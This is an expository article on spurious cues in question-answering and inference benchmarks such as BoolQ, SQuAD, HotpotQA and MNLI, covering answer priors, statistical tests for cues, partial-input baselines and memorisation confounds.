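# Spurious cues in question-answering benchmarks: answer priors, question words, comparison questions and passage length

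## What question-answering benchmarks ask, and what a spurious cue is

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed collection of questions with known answers, which researchers use to measure how well a computer system answers. In the benchmarks discussed here, every question comes with a text, and the score should reflect how well the system finds answers by working out what the text means. Most of these datasets have a training set, from which a model learns, and a test set, which researchers use to score it. Many also have a development set for checking the model during development.

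Other features of the data can also point to the answer. "Yes" may be right more often than "no". Opening a question with "when" limits the answer to a time, even for a reader who hasn't seen the passage. One answer may be more common for questions of the form "is X the same as Y", or for questions with long passages. Researchers call such features artifacts, biases or spurious cues, and a model that has learned them can score well with little reading. It is harder to establish whether a given model has learned them.

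### Five datasets and their formats

The simplest format pairs a passage with a yes/no question. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) contains about 16,000 such questions from anonymised Google searches, each with a Wikipedia paragraph that an annotator picked out as containing the answer. One question is whether the San Jose Sharks have won a Stanley Cup. According to the passage, they reached the finals once, in 2016, and lost, so the reader has to infer that the answer is "no".

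In extractive question answering, the system answers by copying a stretch of words from the passage. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known dataset of this kind, with 107,785 questions that crowdworkers wrote about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. For example, one paragraph describes precipitation as water that "falls under gravity", and the answer to the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

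*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues) pairs queries that people had typed into Google with a whole Wikipedia page each. The system has to return a long answer, usually a paragraph, and where possible a short one, which can be a phrase or a yes or no. One person asked what colour John Wilkes Booth's hair was (jet-black), and another asked whether a phone can make calls in airplane mode (no). Annotators marked no answer for 51% of the examples, and the system also has to recognise these cases.

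Multiple-choice datasets list the candidate answers. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) contains 97,687 questions on 27,933 passages from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18, with four options per question. In its sample passage, a girl hands a letter back to the mailman and tells him that she cannot afford the postage. One question is why she handed it back. The correct option is that "she had already known what was written in the letter", since she later explains that she had learned everything from signs on the envelope. Another option, that she had no money, matches her words almost exactly, so a system that matches words instead of following the story picks that one.

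Finally, some questions need more than one document. For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) had crowdworkers write 112,779 questions about pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. One asks for the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the album "Apple" came out. The paragraph on Mother Love Bone gives his name, Andrew Wood, and a paragraph on another album identifies him as a member of Malfunkshun. HotpotQA also has comparison questions, such as "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" The dataset is still used. The evaluation in *KGCaRe* (2026), which presents a question-answering method built on automatically constructed knowledge graphs, used 500 questions from HotpotQA's development set, 25 of them yes/no and the rest extractive.

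### When a correlation counts as spurious

*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) calls a spurious cue an "artifact" and gives a definition that fits most of the cues above. Let f be a function that returns 1 if an input x, such as a question with its passage, has a certain feature, and 0 otherwise. Let y be the correct answer, D the distribution that the training examples come from, and D* the ideal distribution, meaning the task we want the model to learn. Then f is an artifact if f(x) and y correlate in D but not in D*.

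Whether a cue is spurious depends on D*, and nobody has a sample of D*. Pezeshkpour and colleagues say that drawing one would typically cost far too much. The closest substitute they suggest is to have well-trained experts label examples drawn carefully from the inputs the system will meet in practice. Calling a cue spurious therefore always involves a judgement about what the task is. If most questions people type into Google have the answer yes, that tendency is part of the task when BoolQ is meant to test answering Google queries, but it is a spurious cue when BoolQ is meant to test inference from a paragraph.

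Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the stricter view that no single feature in a test of language understanding should carry any information about the label. Formally, the distribution p(y | x_i) should be uniform for every feature x_i. In their example, the word "amazing" is correlated with positive film reviews, and a system built only to sort reviews would do well to use it. But a competent speaker knows that "amazing" also appears in negated and sarcastic sentences, so a test of understanding has to remove the correlation.

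This seems too strict for question answering. The answer to a "when" question is a time under any sensible D*, so the link between "when" and times is legitimate. But the specific times that are common answers can be peculiar to a dataset. *DROP* (Dua et al., 2019), a benchmark of questions that require discrete reasoning over a paragraph, lists the most common answers in its training set for each question word. For "when", these were "quarter", "end" and "October", which no one would expect from general facts about the word.

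An answer prior is skewed when one answer is correct more often than another across a benchmark's questions. A skewed prior doesn't quite fit either definition, because a system can exploit it without using any feature f, by giving the same answer every time.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also distinguish single-token cues, which they call granular, from abstract patterns. A granular cue is one unit of text, such as a word or a punctuation mark. Some film reviews, for example, contain a rating like 8/10. When the researchers replaced each rating with ten minus its value, the model's prediction flipped for 34% of the reviews they tested. An abstract pattern is not tied to a specific word. Examples are lexical overlap, which is the share of words that two texts have in common, and the frame "is X the same as Y", with any X and Y.

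The distinction matters in practice because counting how often each word occurs with each label can find single-token cues, but it can't find a pattern that nobody has described. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) narrow this gap in *UNMASK* by prompting a language model to propose patterns as small executable tests, which they run over the whole dataset and count like words. They acknowledge that the method still misses cues of topic or style, which are hard to write as tests.

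### In the data, in the model, in the score

Suppose that in an invented yes/no dataset, most questions containing the word "same" have the answer "no". People often make three different claims about such a pattern together.

The first claim is that the cue is in the data, which can be checked by counting examples in the dataset. The second is that a model relies on the cue. For example, the model becomes less likely to answer "no" when "same" is removed from a question without changing its meaning. Such a model has learned a shortcut, which *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of dataset practices, describes as a decision rule that does not carry over well to data of a different kind. The third claim is that this reliance distorts a score, either because the model correctly answers benchmark questions it would have missed by reading, or because it makes errors elsewhere, on questions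 where "same" goes with "yes".

A dataset can contain a cue that a given model doesn't use. The clearest evidence comes from Ravuru and Srivastava, who studied natural language inference, a related task in which a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or leaves open another (the hypothesis). They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MNLI, a large dataset of such pairs, and picked out ten cues that correlated with a label. For each cue, they had a third model edit examples to remove the cue while preserving the relation between the sentences, then measured how much the trained model's probability for the associated label fell. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa on six. Neither model used the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though the odds of its label were ten times higher with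 the pattern than without it (an odds ratio of 10.01). The edits often removed several cues at once, so the measured effects are upper bounds, which strengthens the evidence that the cues with no measured effect weren't used.

Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained one small model on full sentence pairs and another on the hypotheses alone. The full model reached 89.4% accuracy and the hypothesis-only model 61.6%, compared with 33.3% for a constant guess. He concludes that any performance between 33.3% and 61.6% probably rests on spurious correlations. The result shows that the hypotheses contain strong cues, and that a model that sees only the hypotheses will use them. It doesn't show whether the full model uses them too, since a model that sees both sentences may reach the same correct answers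 by comparing them.

A model can also rely on a feature that is not a cue in the data, at least as Pezeshkpour and colleagues define a cue. They found signs that a BERT model trained on BoolQ was sensitive to the form "is X the same as Y", although that form does not correlate with either answer in the dataset. The difference between what a model relies on and the cues in a dataset is larger for large language models, because they have also learned correlations from earlier training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) traces these correlations to pre-training, the long first stage on general text, and treats them as spurious when they no longer hold in the test data. Outsiders often cannot check where a model learned a correlation. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models rely on correlations between a sentence's syntax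 and its subject area, but it describes its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative because the researchers could not confirm that those models had trained on FlanV2, the data in question.

A model can rely on a cue without gaining much from it. If "same" occurs in one question out of a hundred, using it perfectly changes the score by at most one percentage point. Even a common cue can be too weak to help by itself. Clark and colleagues found that the topic of a BoolQ question correlates with its answer, but "yes" is still the best guess for every topic, so knowing the topic alone doesn't improve the guess.

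The two kinds of distortion can also occur separately. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT with a method that discounts the cues they had confirmed, then tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built so that overlapping words no longer signal entailment. Accuracy on HANS rose by 12.58 points, to 65%, while accuracy on MNLI changed by no more than 1.2 points. The retrained model may still use the cues to some extent, but on these figures BERT's shortcuts had caused many errors on HANS while adding little, if anything, to its MNLI score.

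### How cues get into a dataset

Some spurious cues enter when the dataset's makers choose the questions. For BoolQ, Clark and colleagues kept only searches that began with one of thirteen words, such as "did", "is" or "can", and for which Google returned a Wikipedia page among the first five results. An annotator then had to find a passage that answered the question. Any of these filters could shift the balance between yes and no. For example, things that exist may have Wikipedia pages more often than things that don't. Yang and colleagues filtered HotpotQA by difficulty. Its development and test sets contain only questions that their baseline model had failed to answer correctly with high confidence. This changed the mix of questions. Questions whose answer must satisfy several properties at once made up 32% of a sample from the medium-difficulty training set, but 15% of a sample from the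 development set.

Other cues come from the people who write the questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues gave crowdworkers about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions, with the paragraph in view. They asked the workers to avoid its wording and disabled copy and paste. Kwiatkowski and colleagues nonetheless observe that SQuAD's questions often borrow part of the paragraph, so lexical overlap helps locate the answer. Instructions also shape the questions. A reader can answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" from one article alone, so Yang and colleagues added yes/no comparisons to HotpotQA, which gave the dataset a recognisable new form of question, "Are both A and B ...?".

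Professional writers can also introduce spurious cues. Teachers wrote the exams behind RACE, but *Possible Stories* (2022) found, using a model that saw only the answer options, that the options alone help predict the correct answer in RACE and two other multiple-choice datasets. BoolQ's questions avoid cues introduced this way because the people who typed them were not writing for a dataset and did not know the answers.

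The choice of passages is a third source of spurious cues. Rajpurkar and colleagues discarded paragraphs shorter than 500 characters. BoolQ's annotators picked whichever passage contained enough information to answer the question, and Clark and colleagues suspect that plainly factual passages, like the openings of Wikipedia articles, are associated with "yes" answers. In one version of HotpotQA, the system receives the two relevant paragraphs mixed with eight distractors. Yang and colleagues retrieved these distractors by using the question as the search query, so they share vocabulary with it. According to *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of such weaknesses, the answer's position in the passage is a hint in several reading datasets, and a system can answer large parts of HotpotQA without combining sentences.

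Gardner and colleagues give a simple model of how any such bias works. In the model, someone draws examples from an unbiased source in which a feature, such as the word "amazing", appears equally often with positive and negative labels. Whenever the feature appears with a negative label, the person discards the example with probability r and draws again. All the positive examples with the feature remain, but only a share 1 − r of the negative ones, so the proportion of positives among examples with the feature is 1/(2 − r). This is one half when there is no bias and two thirds when the person rejects half of the negative examples. The proportion does not depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more examples by the same procedure does not change the bias and only makes it easier to detect.

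## How a cue is measured in the data and in a model

To test whether questions beginning with "did" have the answer "yes" too often, we need to know how often "yes" would come up if the word made no difference, and how much the count could vary by chance. Gardner and colleagues built a statistical test for this, based on their assumption that no single feature should predict the label.

### Testing one feature at a time

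In a yes/no dataset, the assumption means that half of the examples with any given feature, such as a particular word in the question, should have the answer "yes". The actual share is rarely exactly one half, so the test compares its distance from one half with what chance would produce.

Let n be the number of examples with the feature, p₀ the share of them that should have a given label, and p̂ the share that has it. If the feature makes no difference, each of the n examples has the label with probability p₀, as in n tosses of a weighted coin. The number of examples with the label then has mean np₀ and variance np₀(1 − p₀). Dividing the count by n gives a share with mean p₀ and variance p₀(1 − p₀)/n. The square root of that variance is the standard error, which is roughly how far chance alone moves the share away from p₀. The z-statistic is the observed share minus the expected share,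 divided by the standard error:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

When n is large and the feature makes no difference, z exceeds 3 about once in 740 cases.

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, print the formula without subtracting p₀. As printed, it gives a high score to any common word. The mistake is probably only in the printed formula, because their scores for words in RACE's answer options don't follow that pattern. "And", "above" and "may" score highest, and "the", which must be one of the most common words in the options, isn't among the top seven.

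Testing a word against an even split of answers can overstate the evidence that the word is a cue, because the dataset's answer prior may explain part of the difference. Suppose a dataset has 400 questions that begin with "did", and 280 of them (70%) have the answer "yes". Against an even split, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/400) = 0.025, so z is 0.20/0.025 = 8.0. If the dataset has the same answer prior as BoolQ, where 62.31% of the answers are "yes", even a word unrelated to the answer will occur with "yes" about 62% of the time. With p₀ = 0.6231, the standard error is about 0.0242 and z is only about 3.2. The 280 "yes" answers are 80 more than an even split would give but only about 31 more than the answer prior would give, so the prior accounts for most of the excess.

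Gardner and colleagues tested each word in BoolQ's questions against an even split of "yes" and "no" answers and found that many words were associated with "yes". BoolQ's answer prior would produce this pattern even if no word added information, because 62.31% of the answers are "yes". At that rate, any uninformative word that occurs more than about 400 times gets a z above 5. So the result confirms that BoolQ's answers are skewed, but it doesn't show which words, if any, add information.

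A simple fix leaves their theory intact. Eisenstein (2022) points out in *Informativeness and Invariance* that the assumption of a uniform distribution can be replaced with independence, which means that the labels have the same distribution with the feature as without it. For the z-statistic, this means using the dataset's answer prior as p₀.

The threshold for z depends on how many features are tested. SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind as MNLI, contains about 28,000 distinct words, so testing each at the 1% level would flag about 280 by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divided the significance level by the number of words (a Bonferroni correction), which puts the threshold near z = 5. If only BoolQ's thirteen opening words are tested, the same correction gives a threshold of about 3.2, almost exactly the z of the invented "did" example.

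A weak cue can also have a high z if there are many examples. If 51% of the answers are "yes" instead of the expected 50%, z is 2 with 10,000 examples and 20 with a million. In SNLI, the words with the highest z for the neutral label are "for" and "to", which are very common and deviate only slightly from the expected share. Earlier studies ranked words by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of p̂(y | x)/p̂(y), which does measure strength. But it puts words that occur only once at the top of the list, so those studies needed an arbitrary frequency cut-off. Reporting the observed share, the answer prior and n along with z is more informative than reporting z alone.

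### Should "who" predict a person?

The z-statistic can show a correlation, but whether it is a defect depends on the assumption behind the test. Eisenstein argues that almost no natural dataset could satisfy that assumption.

Eisenstein uses a toy grammar for reviews such as "the pizza was great". Each sentence has a food, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. If reviewers like all foods equally, half of the reviews are positive, and reviewers negate the verb one time in ten whatever their opinion, then nine out of ten sentences with "great" will be positive. The word predicts the label even though the data collection was not flawed. The correlation would disappear only if half of all sentences contained a negation. A larger grammar would require more such coincidences, so Eisenstein expects datasets that fully meet the assumption to be extremely rare.

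He instead asks whether changing the feature changes the label. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" doesn't change a review's sentiment, so any correlation between "pizza" and positive reviews is worth removing. A model should use the word "great", however, because replacing it with "disappointing" reverses the sentiment. This test requires knowledge of the task, because counting alone can't distinguish the two cases.

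Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make a similar distinction with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that, in an example with both the feature and the label, the label would change if something else replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that, in an example with neither, adding the feature would produce the label. They define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. Both probabilities are low for the name of a film's director, and a model should ignore it. In many sentence pairs, the word "not" is necessary for determining the label but not sufficient, so a model goes wrong only if it relies on "not" and ignores the rest of the sentence.

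The strict assumption would rule out the links between "who" and persons and between "when" and times. But the link between "who" and persons is legitimate by Eisenstein's test, because replacing "who" with "when" in the invented question "Who founded the company?" changes the correct answer from a person to a date. "Who" also does well on both of Joshi and colleagues' measures, because changing "who" usually changes the kind of answer, and replacing "when" with "who" usually makes the answer a person. There are exceptions, such as "Who won the World Cup?", where the answer is a team.

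Gardner and colleagues allow a similar exception. In testing whether a phrase such as "with forks" belongs to the verb or to the noun before it, they noted that a phrase with "of" after "have" almost always belongs to the noun. They didn't count this as an artifact, because grammar nearly determines the answer. The same argument can be made for the link between "who" and answers that name a person.

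In extractive question answering, the correct answer is a particular stretch of text, and "a person" is only its type. For the question "Who founded the company?", a passage that names a founder, a lawyer and a buyer leaves three candidates, so a system still has to understand "founded". If the passage names only the founder, the system can pick the one person mentioned and be right. Gardner and colleagues' concern is justified in this case, because the system can answer correctly with less reading than the benchmark is meant to test. The fault lies in the combination of question and passage, and nobody would want to fix it by breaking the link between "who" and people.

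The meaning of an opening word such as "did" doesn't make "yes" a more likely answer to a yes/no question. If the word still correlates with the answer after the answer prior is subtracted, the correlation comes from which questions people asked and which ones the dataset's makers kept.

### Partial-input baselines

A partial-input baseline doesn't require a list of features to test, because a model learns the cues from the data. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure. The researcher chooses which part of the input to keep, removes the rest from every training and test example, then trains a new model from scratch and tests it. If the model does well, the dataset can be solved to some extent without the missing part.

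Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran passage-only and question-only baselines on several reading benchmarks whose makers had often not reported them. For the passage-only baseline, they kept each passage with its answer but attached a random question. For the question-only baseline, they replaced the passage with random words, and where the system had to pick its answer from the passage, they scattered the candidate answers among those words. These substitutions let them use the same networks as before.

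The table below covers SQuAD and three other benchmarks. bAbI consists of twenty sets of questions that a program generated from templates, with a vocabulary of about 150 words. In the Children's Book Test (CBT), the system reads twenty sentences of a story and picks the word missing from the twenty-first out of ten candidates. The CNN dataset pairs news articles with summary sentences that are each missing one name, and it replaces all names with anonymous markers.

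| Benchmark and network | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI task 3 (memory network) | 39% | 22% | 60% |
| bAbI task 18 (memory network) | 93% | 91% | 53% |
| bAbI task 20 (memory network) | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| CBT, verbs (memory network) | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| CBT, prepositions (memory network) | 55.2% | 56.9% | 30.1% |
| CBT, named entities (gated attention reader) | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
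| CNN (gated attention reader) | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD, exact match (QANet) | 70.7% | 0.6% | 10.9% |

On fourteen of the twenty bAbI tasks, passage-only models got more than half of the answers right. Task 20 is the clearest failure, since models got a perfect score from the passage alone. On task 3, a passage-only model beat the network given the full input, but this is weak evidence of a spurious cue because that network reached only 39% and so hadn't learned the task.

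For verbs and prepositions in CBT, the network did slightly better without the story. This isn't very surprising, because the words around a gap often determine which preposition fits. Choosing a preposition from those words requires knowledge of English but not comprehension of the story. A version of the memory network given only the last of the twenty sentences got 37.9% of the prepositions right, compared with 34.1% when given all twenty.

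Kaushik and Lipton judged CNN and SQuAD to be better constructed, but a model given CNN articles without the questions still scores 38.3%. This is far above the 4% or so expected from random guessing among an average of 26 candidate names per article. The right baseline differs between datasets. A question-only model on BoolQ should be compared with the majority baseline of about 62%, because a 50% baseline would overstate how much the model gains from the question.

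SQuAD's figures are the most reassuring in the table. Even on F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, the question-only model scored 4.0 out of 100, against 79.1 for the full model. Kaushik and Lipton concluded that SQuAD is "an unusually carefully-designed and challenging" task.

### Cues that need both parts of the input

Feng and colleagues showed that a dataset can contain a spurious cue even when its partial-input score is low. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis in SNLI. Entailment pairs received the codes A and B, C and D, or E and F. Contradictions received A and F, C and B, or E and D, and neutral pairs received A and D, C and F, or E and B. When the nine combinations are equally common, each code word occurs equally often with every label. A single code word therefore gives a model no information about the label, but a model that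 sees both can predict the label without understanding either sentence. The z-statistic would also miss this cue, since its value would be zero for every code word.

They also found a milder case in the real SNLI. A BERT model trained only on the hypotheses reached 70.10% accuracy, compared with 88.28% for the full input. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, so the model with the extra word solved about 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only model had missed. In one of these, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the premise noun is "camera". Children near cameras tend to be smiling in the training set, so "contradiction" is a good guess. The model makes this guess without the rest of the premise, though it is arguably a sensible inference about photographs.

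This limits what Kaushik and Lipton's result for SQuAD can show. Type matching uses both the question word and the phrases in the passage, and lexical overlap is a relation between the two texts, so a question-only or passage-only model can use neither cue. Both cues could be common in SQuAD even though these models get the low scores in the table.

### Training on the test set

A partial-input baseline needs a training set, but many recent benchmarks have only a test set. For these, researchers usually prompt an existing model with part of the input left out. When the missing part is the image or video, they call this a blind test. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, object that a blind test shows only which questions a model can already answer without the visual input. A model could still learn the benchmark's own regularities later,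 for instance from training data generated with the same templates.

They therefore audit a benchmark before release by training a model on its test set. They divide the questions into five parts and fine-tune a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the text of four, including the correct answers but no images. The model then answers the fifth. They repeat this five times, holding out a different part each time, so that every question has a score from a model that never trained on it. They then average the scores and subtract the model's score before fine-tuning, to measure what it learned from the benchmark rather than what it already knew.

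On VSI-Bench, which has questions about rooms shown on video, the score rose from 24.7 to 42.7. On CV-Bench, another benchmark built from templates, it rose from 47.3 to 60.3. Some regularities are easy to see. The answer to more than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions is "2", and books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 CV-Bench depth questions that mention them.

Fine-tuning exposed a difference in soundness between MMStar and VSI-Bench that an ordinary blind test would have missed. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench. MMStar's makers had already filtered out questions that models could answer blind.

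Brown and colleagues also showed that these regularities can inflate a score. They fine-tuned a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 questions that they had generated from other rooms using VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so most of the improvement probably didn't come from using the video. They then used hand-written filters, aimed at the skewed answers, to remove 54% of VSI-Bench's questions. The fine-tuned model's score without video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap between the two widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. However, the filtered benchmark is much smaller and has a different mix of question types, and Brown and colleagues didn't repeat the audit on it.

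The size of the gain depends on the set-up, and on CV-Bench it varied between about 13 and 18 points across reruns and ways of dividing the questions. It is also a lower bound, since a stronger model might learn more, and it can't reveal cues that involve the picture. A similar audit of a reading benchmark would leave out the passage, so it would miss type matching, which depends on the passage.

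### Questions the model can answer from memory

Fine-tuning on the text of MMMU, a benchmark that requires knowledge of many subjects, instead lowered Qwen2-7B's score by 0.7 points, so there was little to learn from the questions. Yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge from pre-training.

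Question-only scores are now hard to interpret mainly because a model may answer from memorised facts. A model trained from scratch on one dataset has learned little from elsewhere, so the dataset probably explains any success without the passage. Kaushik and Lipton suspected an exception on Who-did-What, a news dataset similar to CNN but with real names. Their question-only model reached 41.8%, against 67.0% with the full input, and they thought it had memorised facts about particular people. Modern language models are trained on Wikipedia, where the passages of BoolQ, SQuAD and HotpotQA come from. Such a model may have memorised that the San Jose Sharks have never won a Stanley Cup, and could then answer a question about it correctly without using either the passage or a spurious cue.

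*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compares models trained on ordinary text with the same models trained on anonymised text, which leaves them few facts to memorise. On SQuAD questions without the passage, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 33.4% after ordinary training and 1.8% after anonymised training, so almost all of the ordinary model's correct answers came from memory. The 1.8% is close to the 0.6% that Kaushik and Lipton's question-only model scored, though the tests differ in other ways.

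Searching the training data for copies of the benchmark doesn't solve this. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a paper on web-search agents, points out that a model can know the required facts from other training text without ever having seen the questions.

Some researchers discard the questions that a model can answer without the passage. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) did so in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, which tested how models cope with later, edited versions of Wikipedia passages. On yes/no questions, this filter also discards lucky guesses and keeps the questions that the model got wrong without the passage. A model that repeats those wrong answers whatever the passage says will score zero on them. This may partly explain why one model, OLMo 2 7B, scored only 12.5% on BoolQ when the passages were very dissimilar to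 its training text, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It scored 71.1% when they were very similar.

*RECON* (2026), a benchmark for memory over long texts, does more to reduce the effect of lucky guesses. Three models attempted each of its 1,604 questions without the text and were told to abstain when unsure. Its makers then removed the 190 questions that at least two models answered correctly.

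Another solution is to write about things no model can know. CL-Bench uses invented legal systems and programming languages, altered facts and obscure material. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 solves less than 1% of its tasks when the text is missing. A high score therefore can't come from memory, and cues in the questions alone can explain little of it. Each text takes about 20 hours of expert work.

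The options in a multiple-choice question also supply information. *EpiQAL* (2026), a benchmark on epidemiology, reports a question-only test in which the models also saw the options. On its factual-recall subset, the average exact-match score fell from 0.78 with the document to 0.12 without it. On the other two subsets, the models still averaged about 0.35 and 0.25 without the document, which *EpiQAL* attributes to the options.

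In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve language models only the answer options, without the questions, from three benchmarks of general knowledge. All of the models did well above chance, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers then read 180 explanations that three of the models had written on ARC before answering. Some explanations relied on shallow cues. In one case a model picked "car engine" because the other options belonged in a kitchen, and it got the question wrong when the researchers replaced "car engine" with "gas stove". More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed what the question had been. When a model guessed the question and chose the right option, its guess matched the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose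 the wrong option. Balepur and colleagues treat the explanations as soft evidence, because an explanation may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but they suggest that not every success without the question comes from a shortcut.

The method used to identify questions with shortcuts also affects conclusions about the benchmark. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding faults in multiple-choice benchmarks, uses three language models to flag questions whose options give the answer away through a shortcut. When models see the full input, they are slightly less accurate on the flagged questions than on the rest. They are much more accurate, however, on the questions that a model can answer from the options alone than on the remaining ones. These questions presumably include many that are easy for a knowledgeable model.

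Brown and colleagues' subtraction partly addresses the same problem by removing what the model knew before fine-tuning, but it can also remove the effect of cues. If a model already leans towards "yes" before it has seen any of BoolQ, it will benefit from the skewed answer prior from the start, and fine-tuning may add nothing. The audit would then show no gain on a dataset with an obvious cue.

### Testing a model on the full input

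Researchers have to test a trained model to find out whether it uses a cue. For each SNLI label, Gardner and colleagues took the fifty words with the highest z and the fifty with the lowest, and fed them one at a time to ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, after it had been trained on SNLI. The average probability of the label was higher for the high-z words than for the low-z words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For RoBERTa on RTE, a far smaller dataset, they measured only entailment and found a difference of 2.2 points. The models had clearly learned the correlations. But no real example consists of one word, and Gardner and colleagues admit that a model may treat a word differently in context.

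Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models*, compare a model's accuracy on ordinary test examples that contain a cue with its accuracy on the rest, and take a positive difference as a sign that the model exploits the cue. For "sleeping" in SNLI, the difference was 30.3 points for FastText, a simple text classifier, and 4.87 for RoBERTa. For "above", the strongest cue they found in RACE, it was 8.73 points for FastText and −0.22 for BERT, so BERT was no more accurate on examples with the cue, even though the cue is strong in the data. The comparison is crude because examples with "sleeping" may be easier. In their other test, which handles this problem better, they duplicate examples with the rarer labels until all labels are equally common among the examples with the cue, then check whether the model still predicts the favoured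 label too often.

Huang and Zhu's study also shows how much the cues available in the data can differ from those a model uses. They trained BERT on complete SNLI pairs and removed the premises only at test time. It scored 45.7%, whereas Feng and colleagues' BERT model, trained on hypotheses alone, scored 70.10%. The hypotheses contain enough cues for a model to score 70%, but the model trained on both sentences seems to have learned only some of them. Part of the difference may also arise because that model had never seen an input without a premise.

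The right test also depends on the kind of feature. If a feature is irrelevant, like a director's name, researchers can change it and check that the prediction stays the same. If it is necessary, like "not" or "who", changing it should often change a good model's prediction, so the test has to hold the feature fixed and vary the rest. The result then depends heavily on what the researcher varies, as Joshi and colleagues showed with RoBERTa-large trained on MNLI. They tested it on pairs that share most of their words but are not entailments. It got 93.6% right when the pairs came from MNLI and 56.2% when they came from HANS, whose sentences also use constructions that are rare in MNLI. The lower score reflects both reliance on lexical overlap and unfamiliar grammar, and the two scores alone can't separate these effects.

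## How often the answer is yes: answer priors in yes/no datasets

BoolQ is useful for studying skewed answer priors because its makers published the share of answers that are "yes", a check on the labels, and the scores of models that saw only part of the input.

### How BoolQ got its labels

After filtering the Google queries, Clark and colleagues gave each question to one annotator. Before seeing the Wikipedia page, the annotator decided whether the question was clear and asked for a fact. The annotator then either marked the question as not answerable or picked the passage and chose "yes" or "no". This produced about 13,000 questions. BoolQ's training set also includes another 3,000 from the training set of Natural Questions.

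To check the labels, three of the researchers answered 110 randomly chosen questions and settled their disagreements by discussion. The annotators' answers matched the agreed answers 90% of the time. Six of the eleven mismatches were debatable, and in the other five the annotator had misunderstood the passage. The researchers considered this good enough to keep one annotator per question and build a larger dataset instead. With only 110 questions, the standard error is almost three percentage points, so the true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%.

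In BoolQ, 62.31% of the answers are "yes", but nobody knows the share among all yes/no queries to Google, so it is unclear how much of the skew comes from the selection of questions. Annotation may have added to the skew. Clark and colleagues observe that the passages rarely contain negation, so an annotator usually has to infer a "no" from some other fact. For example, one passage says that a television series is filmed in Toronto, which implies that it isn't filmed in the White House. If the page has no such fact, the annotator is likely to mark the question "not answerable", which removes it from the dataset. In Gardner and colleagues' model of biased collection, discarding about 40% of the "no" questions turns an even mix into one with 62% "yes" answers.

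### Yes rates in other datasets

BoolQ's skew is mild compared with that of several other datasets. Clark and colleagues report that 80% of the yes/no answers are "yes" in QuAC, a dataset of conversations in which people ask about a Wikipedia article they can't see. They found the same share in MS MARCO, a set of search-engine questions with free-form answers. They identified about 38,000 yes/no questions in MS MARCO by looking for answers that start with "yes" or "no", a method they describe as noisy.

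In *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?*, Rosenthal, Bornea and colleagues (2021) report that the answer is yes for 80% of the answerable yes/no questions in the English part of TyDi QA, a multilingual dataset.

Glushkova, Machnev and colleagues (2020) built *DaNetQA*, a Russian dataset that imitates BoolQ. They had no access to search queries, so they asked crowdworkers to write questions and suggested more than 50 opening phrases. They then searched for Wikipedia pages, extracted paragraphs with a BERT-based model and took a majority vote on each answer. About 78% of the 2,691 answers are "yes", 16 percentage points more than in BoolQ. This is probably because crowdworkers wrote the questions on request, and may have started from facts they already knew. But the two datasets also differ in language and in how the passages were chosen, so this is only a guess.

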